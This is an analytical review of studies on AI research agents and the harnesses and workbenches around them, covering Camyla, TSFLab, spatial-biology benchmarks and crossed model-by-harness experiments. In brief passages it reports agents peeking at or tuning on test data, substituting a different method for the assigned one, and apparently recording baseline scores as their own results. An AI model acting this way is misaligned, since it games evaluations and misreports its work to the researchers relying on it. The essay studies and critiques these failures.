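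One point of noise is realistic for the optic-disc task. Four trials of roughly the same design under the first proposal scored between 0.744 and 0.768, and the score later rose from 0.799 to 0.819 after a minor fix that left the architecture unchanged. The dataset has only eight evaluation images, and the 10.5-point gain over the baseline is not statistically significant (p = 0.195). Camyla's second run there ended below the baseline, at 0.697. The problem is probably smaller on most of the other datasets, which have more evaluation images, but a separate test set the system never saw during the search would have avoided it.

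Gao and colleagues tested all 40 wins across the two runs for significance. At least one of the two scores improved significantly in 28 of them, and in 20 after correcting for the number of experiments. The tests don't correct for the selection of the winning network. For 3D scans, they also treat neighbouring slices of one patient as separate samples, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge makes the p-values somewhat too low.

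The win count also depends on which baseline is used. For a dataset of ultrasound images of mouse brain tumours, the CamylaBench inventory lists the best baseline score as 50.1%, but the win count is based on 42.7%. With the higher figure, the Sonnet run would lose this dataset and the DeepSeek run would need the tiebreak.

AutoNNUNet, a conventional tuning program, adjusts nnU-Net's settings by Bayesian optimisation and uses no language model. If we apply the win rule to its scores, it beats the baseline on 10 of the 26 blind datasets, as many as Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Camyla made its largest gain on a set of lung cancer scans, from 23.2% to 41.8%, but AutoNNUNet reached 47.3% on the same scans. The baseline there was evidently weak, so much of the gain didn't require a new research idea. Camyla still has the higher average Dice over all 31 datasets, at 65.9% for its DeepSeek run against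 64.3% for AutoNNUNet.

Camyla writes a paper for every win, and Gao and colleagues had people and AI models rate the 40 papers alongside 90 published ones. Senior reviewers gave Camyla's papers 3.31 out of 5, between the averages for top-tier journals (3.36) and second-tier journals (3.22). But these reviewers read standardised summaries, so they couldn't have spotted a lucky selection or a shortcut in the code. An AI reviewer that read the full manuscripts placed Camyla's papers closer to the second tier.

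### Changing the model that has the ideas

The two Camyla runs come closer to a controlled experiment than the comparison with rival agents, because the only intended difference between them was the idea-generating model. Across all 31 datasets, wins rose from 18 with DeepSeek to 22 with Sonnet, while mean Dice fell slightly, from 65.9% to 65.2%.

Both can happen because of the tiebreak. The DeepSeek run won 16 datasets on Dice and 2 on HD95, while the Sonnet run won 11 on each. Counting only Dice wins would put the DeepSeek run ahead. In four of its HD95 wins, the Sonnet run had a slightly lower Dice than the baseline.

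DeepSeek's run was also longer, with 863 trials to Sonnet's 514, which may explain some of its higher Dice. In the optic-disc example, the first proposal had already beaten the baseline, so under Camyla's stated stopping rule the search would have ended at 0.768 instead of 0.819. After ten trials per dataset, the two runs were almost level, with 15 and 16 wins. With only one run per model, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

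Gao and colleagues emphasise that at least one of the two runs won on 24 of the 31 datasets. Both runs won on only 16. These figures resemble pass@2 and pass^2 respectively, although the two runs used different models. By this measure, Camyla finishes reliably but improves on the baseline considerably less reliably.

Completion stayed at 100% with either model, so the choice of idea generator doesn't seem to affect completion in this system. But the swap is only limited evidence on whether workbenches matter more than model capability, because it left the coding agents unchanged, and they probably have more effect on whether an experiment runs.

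### What could explain the completion gap

Better models don't seem to explain Camyla's lead. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the code, but Gao and colleagues' project page lists GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 for the experiment stage. Two rival set-ups ran nearly the same models in Claude Code and completed 16 and 15 datasets, compared with Camyla's 26. Claude Code with the more expensive Opus 4.6 completed 18. So changing the model within Claude Code changed the total by at most three datasets, while switching from Claude Code to Camyla with similar models added ten or eleven.

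This is the study's best evidence for the view that infrastructure matters more. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since Camyla also used DeepSeek or Sonnet for its ideas and could draw on two coding models at once. It also covers only models available in early 2026. Still, the result is hard to explain by Camyla having a stronger coding model, and it is unlikely to be chance. Camyla finished every dataset that the best rival did, plus eight more. If each of those eight had been equally likely to favour either system, all eight would favour Camyla only once in 256 times.

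It is much harder to credit the gap to CamylaNet, because the rival agents had its documentation too. If they used CamylaNet, the gap must come from something else in Camyla. If they didn't, the study compares an agent that had to use a workbench with agents that only had the option. Gao and colleagues don't report whether the rival agents used CamylaNet, or how many of their runs crashed, ran out of time or stopped early. The logs they describe releasing cover only Camyla's runs.

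The second possibility could still support a version of their claim. Camyla runs the one-epoch check on every candidate, whereas a general coding agent that has only read about the check may skip it. A workbench might then improve reliability mainly when the harness enforces its use. That would make the harness as important as the workbench, but the study doesn't test this.

The ablations don't settle the matter, because none of them removes CamylaNet. Gao and colleagues replaced the search rule with equal turns for all proposals, the memory with raw logs, and the five suggestions with a single correction. They did this on the five development datasets. One of these, the set of lung cancer scans, dominates the averages:

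| Version of Camyla | Wins (of 5) | Mean Dice gain, all five datasets | Mean Dice gain without the lung scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | +4.1 | +0.5 |
| Without the search rule | 3 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| Without the layered memory | 2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Without the five suggestions | 3 | +3.0 | 0.0 |

These averages come from the detailed results. The ablation summary gives the complete system's mean gain as 1.85 points, which doesn't match its per-dataset figures. The complete version does best by either set of figures, but the differences outside the lung scans are about half a point to a point, and with one result per version and dataset, we can't tell how much of that is noise.

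The ablations measure the quality of results, but the bottleneck claim is about whether the system finishes. Every reduced version still returned a score on all five datasets, so none of the three mechanisms seems necessary for finishing, at least when the other two remain. CamylaNet may be what lets the system finish, but so may the paired coding agents, the automatic attempts to repair crashed code, and the large number of trials, since no ablation removed any of them.

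Camyla can make about 60 attempts on each dataset, so its completion rate is closer to a pass@k than to the reliability of a single attempt. If one attempt has a 60% chance of producing a working experiment and attempts are independent, five attempts produce at least one 99% of the time. Autoresearch agents also try repeatedly, but Gao and colleagues don't say how many attempts or how much computing time the agents had. The "identical training budgets" in the paper apply to Camyla's networks and the baselines. Camyla used an average of 88 GPU-hours per dataset in each run, plus $23 to $26 in language model fees.

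After five trials per dataset, Camyla had won on 39% of all 31 datasets in the DeepSeek run and on 29% in the Sonnet run. Claude Code with MiniMax won on 46% of the blind datasets, but without its number of trials, we can't tell which system searches more efficiently.

### What counts as completed

Gao and colleagues define the research task as producing a complete manuscript from a dataset, but Camyla stops without writing one if no trial beats the baseline. By that definition, it completed 14 and 18 of the 26 blind tasks. The figure of 26 is the number of experiments that ran successfully, which is a reasonable but less demanding measure of reliability.

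On two blind datasets, the DeepSeek run has the same Dice and HD95 as the baseline to two decimal places. The system probably entered the baseline as its own best result after failing to improve on it. Each attempt on these datasets used more than 180 GPU-hours, so new networks probably did train, and the completion count may well be correct. But if the system did enter the baseline's scores as its own, the average Dice for that run is slightly too high.

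Camyla's record of zero drift from the original plan is even less comparable. Gao and colleagues say that it holds "by construction", because Camyla writes its own proposals and its design keeps the code close to them. But in their logs for a dataset of bone tumours in X-rays, the first six networks used the attention module at the centre of the proposal and scored far below the baseline. In the seventh trial, Camyla replaced the module with a different kind of attention and beat the baseline. This seems to be a clear deviation from the plan, which is how the study defines drift for the other agents.

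Abandoning a bad idea was the right decision there, and drift is a fault only if the final paper misdescribes what the agent did. Camyla sensibly guards against that by comparing the proposal with the code before writing, then rewriting the description of the method to match what the agents built. This makes the paper more accurate, but it doesn't mean the research followed the original plan.

### Later work and what the comparison supports

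There seems to be no independent replication of the Camyla comparison yet. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Machine Learning with Evidence-based Planning* (2026) reports a related result for another system, MedicalMLOmni, which runs on the fairly small model Qwen3-30B. MedicalMLOmni averaged a Dice score of 0.910 over eight segmentation benchmarks, beating the second-best method, nnU-Net, by 0.019. This is further evidence that a system can beat strong baselines in this field without a frontier model. It doesn't show what a stronger model would have added, and because the segmentation comparison concerns accuracy, it is little evidence of how often such systems finish.

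The Camyla study reports only parts of the four measurements needed to test the bottleneck claim. A fair test would also give every agent the same number of trials. The study does support the conclusion that Camyla as a whole finishes segmentation experiments more reliably than the six alternatives, including two that used nearly the same coding models. The cause could be the workbench, the harness that forces agents to use it, or the number of attempts.

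## Experiments that add or remove a workbench around the same agent

Gao and colleagues never ran Camyla without its workbench, CamylaNet, so their study can't show what the workbench contributes. In a more direct test published in October 2026, Shen and colleagues gave one agent the same forecasting research tasks with TSFLab, with each of two older codebases, and with an empty directory. They also removed parts of TSFLab one at a time.

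### How TSFLab runs an experiment

TSFLab consists of a guide, a collection of knowledge cards, an experiment runner and a procedure for accepting updates. The guide has an entry file of conventions and commands, and 17 sets of instructions that the agent opens as needed for jobs such as adding a dataset or reproducing a paper. The cards describe the workbench's 323 forecasting methods, 93 datasets and 71 components that several methods share. An agent can screen candidates by their summaries, read a full card to choose settings, and consult the original paper and code only if questions remain.

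Suppose an agent is setting up a test of PatchTST, a forecasting method that cuts each time series into short patches. The test uses ETTh1, a standard set of hourly energy data, and covers four forecast horizons with two random seeds for each.

1. The agent reads the two cards. The PatchTST card warns that the method ignores interactions between variables and that a patch can't be longer than the input. The ETTh1 card specifies the first 14,400 rows, split 6:2:2 into training, validation and test data. It also warns about code that drops the last batch, as Informer's did.
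2. The agent writes a short configuration file. The file combines ready-made settings for the training, the dataset and the method, and lists the horizons and seeds. The agent doesn't write a training script.
3. The runner expands the file into eight runs, checks them, and reads the number of input variables, seven, from the data.
4. The runner reserves GPUs and trains the models. If a run fails, it can resume from the last complete epoch.
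5. Each run leaves a record of its full configuration, scores, timing and trained model, and adds a row to a results table. The row carries a fingerprint of the data, the task, and the training and evaluation settings. When the agent asks for a comparison, the software ranks methods only within one protocol and shows how much the scores vary between seeds.

New methods and fixes have to pass automated tests and limits on code complexity. A separate agent with read-only access then compares the code with the paper it implements. Problems in research sessions also lead to changes. For example, Shen and colleagues revised the instructions and the runner after some agents looked at test data too early. They didn't measure how much this update procedure contributes to the results below.

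### One agent, four starting points

The agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Luna, a cheap, lightweight model. Codex received the same prompts, raw data, network access and time limits in every setting. The rival codebases were TSLib, an older library, and TFB, a framework for benchmarking forecasting methods. In the empty directory, the agent had only PyTorch, a general machine learning library.

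For the reproduction task, Shen and colleagues chose four forecasting papers from June 2026 or later that had no official code and were missing from all three codebases. The agent had four hours and one GPU to reproduce each paper's results, and tried each paper three times. The papers leave out details such as the batch size or the learning rate, so the agent had to choose some settings itself. For the benchmarking task, the agent compared eight existing methods on two new datasets three times, for a total of 48 results.

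| Starting point | Reproductions accepted (of 12) | Hours per accepted reproduction | Benchmark results accepted (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSFLab | 12 | 1.96 | 42 |
| TSLib | 10 | 2.61 | 30 |
| TFB | 7 | 2.46 | 16 |
| Empty directory | 8 | 3.50 | 26 |

The reproduction result is encouraging but rests on few attempts. Four of the 24 attempts with TSFLab or an empty directory failed, all with the empty directory. If the workbench made no difference, chance would produce that split about 5% of the time. In the same comparison between TSFLab and TSLib, both failures were with TSLib, which would happen by chance 24% of the time. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest because three attempts at the same paper tend to succeed or fail together.

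A reproduction could be accepted without matching the paper's results. Two reviewing agents checked how the session split the data, fitted the scaling, selected the trained version and evaluated the test set, and a third settled disagreements. TSFLab's runner does all of this automatically, so the test partly measures whether agents avoid the errors the runner is built to prevent. Those errors would invalidate any study, though, and accuracy was also higher with TSFLab. With it, 73% of the 96 scheduled results came within 10% of the paper's error, compared with 21% to 46% in the other settings.

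The workbench also reduced the number of tokens used per accepted reproduction from 0.71 million to 0.43 million, excluding text re-read from the cache. Most of this reduction comes from having fewer failures, since the agent used nearly as many tokens per attempt with TSFLab (0.43 million) as in the empty directory (0.47 million).

TSFLab's benchmarking lead is larger but harder to interpret. TSFLab already contained all eight methods, so the agent could run them without writing any code, while TSLib and TFB contained only three. Shen and colleagues had selected the other five because TSFLab had them and the other two didn't, and they say the task measures the combined benefit of the catalogue and the runner. The larger catalogue helps a researcher who needs those five methods, but adding them to TSLib beforehand would have reduced the lead. Even with all eight methods included, six of TSFLab's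 48 results failed the review.

In a smaller pilot, the agent had 90 minutes to develop a forecasting method. It reached the lowest test error with TSFLab on both datasets and took less time, but it didn't find a method that substantially outperformed the leading ones.

### Why one codebase did worse than an empty directory

The agent completed fewer tasks with TFB than with no workbench. Shen and colleagues attribute this mostly to substitution, in which the agent implemented a different method from the one it was assigned. The resulting code may run without errors, but it doesn't test the assigned method.

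Missing methods can't be the whole explanation, because TSLib lacked the same five methods as TFB and the agent still completed 30 of the 48 benchmark results with it. The three methods that both contain account for 18 results, so at least 12 of the 30 came from methods that the agent had to add. With TFB, it completed only 16, fewer than the included methods account for. TFB seems to be harder to extend. Its largest model implementation has 2,071 lines, compared with 505 in TSFLab, and agents that used TFB for benchmarking added about twice as much code as those that used TSLib.

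The agent may also have given up earlier with TFB, where it used only 0.28 million tokens per reproduction attempt, far fewer than in the other three settings. One plausible reason is that when the right method is hard to fit into the framework, the agent can easily substitute a working method that is already there, whereas in an empty directory it has to build or download something anyway. Shen and colleagues didn't test this. Whatever the reason, a codebase designed for human researchers can make an agent less reliable, so simply advising people to add infrastructure is too crude.

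### Removing one part at a time

Shen and colleagues repeated the 12 reproduction attempts with one part of TSFLab missing.

| Version of TSFLab | Accepted (of 12) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 | – |
| Without the guide | 3 | Agents wrote their own data loaders and split ETTh1 in the wrong places |
| Without the knowledge cards | 8 | Agents reused fewer components and wrote more code |
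| Without the runner | 5 | Agents tuned on test scores or averaged errors incorrectly |

All nine rejected attempts without the guide had the wrong split boundaries for ETTh1. The ETTh1 card, which gives the correct split, and the runner that applies it were both still available, but the agents apparently didn't use them because no instructions pointed to them. This fits one possible explanation for Camyla's lead, that a workbench helps mainly when something makes the agent use it. The guide's large effect also rests on one mistake about one dataset, so it may not be typical of other research tasks.

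The mistakes made without the runner are silent. For example, averaging the errors of each batch gives too much weight to the windows in the last batch if that batch is smaller than the others. These failures are the best direct evidence here for an execution contract.

Without the cards, by contrast, the agent used about as many tokens per accepted reproduction as it did with the complete workbench, but it duplicated existing code. Shen and colleagues don't say why the reviewers rejected those four attempts.

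The agent did worse with two of the incomplete versions than in the empty directory, where it completed 8 of 12 attempts. The benefit of the complete workbench therefore can't be found by adding up the benefits of its parts. An agent without the guide has to navigate a large unfamiliar codebase, and one without the runner has to write training code that fits the rest. Neither problem arises in an empty directory. With 12 attempts per version, the exact order of the settings could easily change in a repeat.

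### Changing the model instead

Shen and colleagues then kept the complete workbench and replaced the agent. Codex with the larger GPT-6 Sol completed all 12 reproductions, and Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 completed 11. Both needed about half as many tool calls as GPT-6 Luna. Sol cost 18 times as much as Luna, and Sonnet an estimated 9 times as much, because each token costs 20 times as much and the stronger models saved too few tokens to offset the higher price.

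These results show that a cheap model with a good workbench can match expensive models with the same workbench. But Luna reached 12 out of 12, so a stronger model had no room to improve the completion rate. Testing whether Sol has an advantage would require harder papers. The Sonnet run also changed the harness, so only the comparison between Luna and Sol isolates the effect of the model.

Shen and colleagues did not run the most informative test, which is Sol or Sonnet without the workbench. Luna completed 8 alone and 12 with TSFLab, and Sol completed 12 with TSFLab, but comparing the workbench with a better model also requires a result for Sol alone. The published results are compatible with Sol alone completing 12, which would make a better model a full substitute for the workbench on these tasks, or 8, which would mean that only the workbench helps.

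The cost comparison depends less on the missing test, because Sol would have to use less than a twentieth of Luna's tokens to be cheaper, which is unlikely without a workbench. But even if all of Sol's fresh tokens had been output, the most expensive kind, an accepted reproduction would have cost only about $4 before cache reads. A team that reproduces a few papers a year could reasonably pay that instead of building a workbench. The relative cost matters more for a project with thousands of runs.

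### A field-specific agent in spatial biology

A second set of evidence comes from biology, mostly from LatchBio, a company that builds its own agent for analysing biological data. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 146 problems from spatial biology, which measures where in a tissue each gene is active. Each problem starts from real data just before one step of an analysis, such as removing poor-quality cells or identifying cell types. A program checks the answer, and every agent attempts every problem three times.

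Claude Opus 4.5 ran in three harnesses: a minimal one, Claude Code, and LatchBio's agent. Sonnet 4.5 ran in only the first two.

| Percentage of attempts correct | Minimal harness | Claude Code | LatchBio's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, all tasks | 28.3 | 45.1 | – |
| Opus 4.5, all tasks | 38.4 | 48.1 | 61.7 |
| Opus 4.5, quality control | 21.7 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
| Opus 4.5, cell typing | 35.9 | 38.9 | 57.7 |
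| Opus 4.5, clustering | 33.3 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| Opus 4.5, spatial analysis | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

Moving Opus from the minimal harness to LatchBio's agent raised its score by 23 points, more than the 18-point gap between the best and worst of seven models in the minimal harness. Sonnet in Claude Code also beat Opus in the minimal harness.

The breakdown by task is more useful for judging workbenches. Most of the gain in clustering, which takes several steps of programming, came from Claude Code, a general coding agent. Claude Code helped much less with quality control and cell typing, where LatchBio's agent added 26 and 19 points. Those two tasks depend on knowledge of the field. In some spatial assays, for example, a sensible filter keeps cells with as few as 5 to 20 detected genes, but most of the models used thresholds of 100 to 200, which suit a different technology. A guide could supply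 the right number in one sentence. The categories are small, though, with only 20 problems in quality control. LatchBio's agent also did worse than Claude Code on spatial analysis.

LatchBio's agent differs from the others in its prompts, tools and control flow at once, and Workman and colleagues don't separate their effects, so this isn't a pure test of a workbench. They also work for LatchBio, whose agent won. An agent and a benchmark from the same company may share conventions about how to analyse data, which would help the agent without making its answers more correct. There is some reason to worry about this, because according to LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, the benchmark had marked valid analyses wrong on some problems. When the company kept only the 115 problems that an independent expert had solved, scores rose by 11.6 points on average, although the ranking of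 the models stayed the same.

### Errors that a workbench might prevent

*scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did the same for single-cell sequencing, which measures gene activity cell by cell. It tested eight models on 394 problems in one minimal harness, so it can't compare harnesses. Accuracy ranged from 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 52.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. It varied even more between measurement platforms than between models. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 59.1% on the easiest platform and 26.4% on the hardest, which has unusual data structures and little public documentation.

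Workman and colleagues say that the models differ mainly on steps that require judgement, but in their results the best and worst models are 32 points apart on normalisation, a fairly routine correction of the raw counts, and 28 points apart on finding genes whose activity differs between groups. A workbench could turn normalisation into a function call, so some of the difference between strong and weak models is in work that infrastructure could do.

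LatchBio's later post, *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology*, describes a particularly clear error in a task that involved testing 24,919 genes for differences between male and female donors, using about 10,000 measured spots of tissue from eight people. A careful analyst would combine the spots from each donor and find a difference in about 1.2% of the genes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reported 93.9% in all six runs, and two versions of Claude Opus reported roughly 92% to 94%. The models had treated the spots as independent samples, although they came from only eight people. Accuracy across the whole benchmark, which by then had 159 tasks, was almost the same for GPT-5.4 (57.4%) and GPT-5.5 (57.6%).

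A runner that always combines measurements by donor would prevent this mistake, much as TSFLab's runner prevents scaling on test data. LatchBio instead recommends training models on statistical design. LatchBio tried neither approach, so its examples don't show which would work better.

Another of its examples shows how a workbench could make things worse. Several models applied the standard normalisation for single-cell sequencing to a panel of only 374 genes, which turned an expected correlation of 0.31 between two genes into about −0.16. A workbench that applied this normalisation by default would repeat the error in every run.

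The choice of general-purpose harness seems to make little difference when the agent does the whole analysis. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 24 tasks that required them to get from raw data to a scientific conclusion. Four models ran both in Pi, a minimal harness, and in their own vendor's harness. They succeeded in 20 of 288 attempts with Pi and 24 of 288 with the vendors' harnesses. The best of all 15 pairs of model and harness succeeded in only 8 of 72 attempts, so a difference between harnesses would have been hard to see. None of the pairs included LatchBio's agent, which would have been the more relevant comparison.

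Success rates were higher in the single-cell version, *scBench-Long* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code passed 16 of 63 runs. GPT-5.5 passed 10 of 63 in both Codex and Pi, but solved different tasks in each, according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*. Equal totals can hide an effect of the harness. In both benchmarks, agents often took plausible steps but reached the wrong conclusion. *EpiBench* (2026) found the same in epigenomics, the study of chemical marks that regulate genes.

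### Naming the tools

Alina Kurjan and Adam Cribbs of Entelo Bio isolated one thing a workbench can supply, the choice of tools. Their benchmark, *FlowBench*, tested 23 models from three providers in a single harness. Some prompts named the programs to use, such as kallisto for measuring gene activity, while others gave only the data and the biological goal. A plan passed if it included every tool in at least one of the combinations that Kurjan and Cribbs had listed as valid in advance.

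In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Cribbs reports that most models scored at or near 100% on standard prompts when the tools were named, but every model scored between 44% and 57% when they weren't. Price made almost no difference, although the most expensive model cost about 792 times as much as the cheapest. He concludes that a bigger model probably won't close the gap.

This result is weaker support for guides and knowledge cards than it looks. A few words in the prompt achieved what no change of model did, but those words named the tools and so contained most of the answer, which makes very high scores unsurprising. The agent only had to write a plan, and naming a tool doesn't help it interpret results. A workbench would also have to select the right tools for goals its builders hadn't seen, which is harder than naming them for a known test question.

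Cribbs reports that all models failed the same block of prompts because they chose the wrong tools. The range without names may be narrow because the models all lack the same knowledge, or because the list of valid combinations is too short, as the list of accepted answers was for some SpatialBench problems. An expert could help settle this by trying the failed prompts without seeing the list.

Other results from the same study favour model capability. Opus 4.7 with no bioinformatics harness planned as accurately as the strongest closed system, so that system's harness apparently added nothing to planning accuracy. Models also differed greatly when Kurjan and Cribbs gave them data broken beyond repair. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 75% of cases and never forced a bad repair, while the older o3 forced one in 50%. *FlowBench* nevertheless concludes that agent architecture and better-judged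 refusals, "not model scale", will drive progress. Its evidence supports that conclusion better for planning than for handling faults.

Within the harness, asking the model to review its plan for missing steps raised the share of structurally complete plans by 30.3 points to 100%. But sending validation errors back to the model in the same conversation and asking it to try again lowered completeness by 23.7 points. Feedback in a fixed format can evidently do harm, depending on how the agent uses it.

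For routine work, a strong agent may not need a specialised workbench. *BioAgent Bench* found that agents with frontier models could complete multi-step bioinformatics pipelines "without elaborate custom scaffolding", though each task came with its own prompt and required a concrete output. Models are also improving on less routine analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of a set of difficult genomics problems, whereas GPT-5 scored below 5% when the company began building the original version of the benchmark. The two versions aren't identical, but the change is large enough that the 44–57% range may not be a permanent limit.

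## Experiments that vary model and harness together

A crossed design runs every model under every harness, which avoids gaps like the missing test of GPT-6 Sol without TSFLab. Several experiments published in 2026 use this design, but they vary the harness and not the workbench, and most use coding, question answering or clinical tasks.

### How a crossed design divides the scores

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a small crossed design to test their Binding Constraint Thesis, that the harness often matters more than the model. Three models ran under three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project and hidden tests check the fix. The harnesses differed as follows:

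- The minimal harness keeps every past step in the context, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call.
- The improved harness summarises older steps, retrieves the relevant ones, describes fewer tools, returns errors in a set form and retries up to three times.
- The full harness also has the agent check its work at every step, detects repeated actions, validates outputs and can return to an earlier state.

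Each combination attempted all the tasks twice. The table gives the average percentage solved.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The analysis treats each run's score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

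GPT-5.4 scored 64 and 63 in its two runs under the full harness, an average of 63.5. The overall average is 58.1, GPT-5.4 is 0.9 points above it, and the full harness is 5.1 points above it, so the score would be 64.1 if the two effects added up. The interaction is the difference between 63.5 and 64.1, or −0.6. The noise is each run's difference from 63.5, which is +0.5 for the first run and −0.5 for the second.

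Squaring each effect and averaging over all the runs gives the variance due to each part. Here the harness accounts for 16.7 squared points (87% of the total), the interaction for 1.8, the model for 0.6 and noise for 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues instead summarise the grid with two averages. The variance across harnesses for a given model averages 18.5, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models for a given harness, 2.4. Both averages include the interaction between model and harness, so this ratio is much smaller than the roughly 30 to 1 ratio between the variance due to harness alone and the variance due to model alone.

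Changing the harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13.0 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Changing the model under a fixed harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The full harness added little cost, with model fees of about $78 for all three models compared with $71 for the minimal harness. Judging by the logs, the full harness helped mainly by checking the agent's work, for example by detecting that a fix had broken something else.

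Each model came first under one of the three harnesses, which is a good reason to distrust rankings based on a single harness. But some of these leads are tiny. Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by half a point under the improved harness, or one extra solved task in two runs.

Results varied surprisingly little between runs of the same model and harness. No two runs differed by more than one task in total, whereas a difference of about two would be typical if even ten of the 100 tasks had a 50% chance of success. Repeating runs on the same tasks doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, however. A model difference of 2.5 points could easily reverse on another hundred tasks, although a harness gain of 8.5 to 13 points probably wouldn't.

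### How the choice of models sets the ratio

Zhang and colleagues picked these three models because they were almost tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. Switching between them was therefore likely to have only a small effect.

The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared, so it's a poor measure of how useful a harness is. Suppose we add a fourth model that solves 30% of the tasks under the minimal harness. The variance across models under that harness would rise from 1.7 to about 102. If the new model gained as much from the better harnesses as the others do on average, the ratio for the whole grid would fall from 7.8 to about 0.18, even though the full harness would still add ten points.

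The thesis covers only frontier models of comparable capability, so this doesn't refute it. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they judge comparability by leaderboard scores, which depend on harnesses.

The ratio also depends on which harnesses are compared. Without the minimal harness, it would be 3.3, and Kimi K2.6 gained only 1.5 points from the improved harness to the full one. Even the full harness may be weak by current standards. Its best score was 65.5% on a benchmark that frontier systems have since saturated.

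A second coding experiment had the opposite result. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired a harder benchmark of software problems and ran three open-weight models under three existing harnesses on all 642 tasks. The mini-swe-agent harness gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Percentage solved | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
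|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The task explains 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7%, the harness 0.3%, and the interaction between model and harness 0.4%. The remaining 65% is variation between runs on the same task. Because only one attempt was counted for each combination of task, model and harness, that 65% also includes any effect of some harnesses working better on particular tasks.

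These shares look tiny because Dan and colleagues analysed single attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails. Zhang and colleagues analysed averages over 100 tasks, in which differences between tasks mostly disappear. Among the averages in the table above, the model accounts for about 80% of the variance, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%. Zhang and colleagues' method gives a ratio of harness to model variance of 0.22.

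Most scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for any harness to help, but this ceiling doesn't explain why the model matters more. Depending on the harness, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 41 to 45 of the 51 hardest tasks, and Inkling solved 21 to 32. Both the harness and the model make a bigger difference on these tasks, and the ratio falls to 0.13.

The harness had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million under all three harnesses.

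### Harnesses and finishing the task

*MedicalHarness* (October 2026) has the largest complete grid. Five open-weight models with 26 to 120 billion parameters ran under five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, with three runs of each of 107 tasks. Each model had the same server, context window and one-hour limit under every harness. The tasks come from medicine but are mostly clinical and office work:

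- MedTool asks the agent to choose and calculate the right clinical scores from a patient's record.
- MedMemory asks for one fact from a history of 70 to 100 consultations.
- MedPlanning covers data work, such as finding the clinical trials that a patient could join, and is the closest to research.
- MedWeb involves resolving insurance denials and referrals in a browser.

| | MedTool | MedMemory | MedPlanning | MedWeb |
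|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.2% | 47.4% | 36.4% | 73.2% |
| Harness | 5.3% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Interaction | 9.5% | 14.4% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| Variation between runs | 12.0% | 12.8% | 39.8% | 8.0% |
| Ratio, all five models | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Ratio, three main models | 0.82 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

The model accounts for more of the variance than the harness on all four kinds of task. But the last two rows show with real data, as the hypothetical fourth model did above, that the comparison depends on which models are included. With only the three models in the study's main table, the harness-to-model ratio on MedTool rises from 0.18 to 0.82, and on MedMemory the harness outweighs the model.

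The effect of a harness can depend heavily on the model. On MedWeb, GPT-OSS-120B completed 26% of the tasks under Claude Code and at most 3% under each of the other four harnesses, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed between 32% and 47% under all five. Someone who tested GPT-OSS-120B only under Codex, one of those four, would conclude that it can do almost none of these tasks.

The study's most useful result for reliability is that, in nine of ten cases on MedTool and MedMemory, the harnesses differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good their answers were. Quality on questions that every harness answered usually varied by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of runs with an answer varied by as much as 0.54. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the harness ZeroClaw reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 MedTool runs.

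This resembles the Camyla comparison, where the advantage also seemed to be mostly in completing the work. The measured effect of infrastructure will therefore tend to be larger in studies of completion than in studies of the quality of finished work.

Swapping a whole harness doesn't show which part of it helped, so *MedicalHarness* also includes a purpose-built harness whose mechanisms can be switched off separately. Without summaries of older steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on MedWeb fell by 39 points, because the accumulated history exceeded a deliberately low input limit in 67 of 72 runs. The commercial and open-source harnesses, run with the models' full context windows, summarised in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarising can explain little of the difference between those harnesses.

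Removing the written plan cut GPT-OSS-120B's success on MedWeb by 18 points, to about zero, but made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Whether adding planning to the harness was useful therefore depended on the model.

### Are stronger models less sensitive to the harness?

If models are gradually making infrastructure unnecessary, stronger models should depend less on their harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered this prediction before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions three times under three harnesses:

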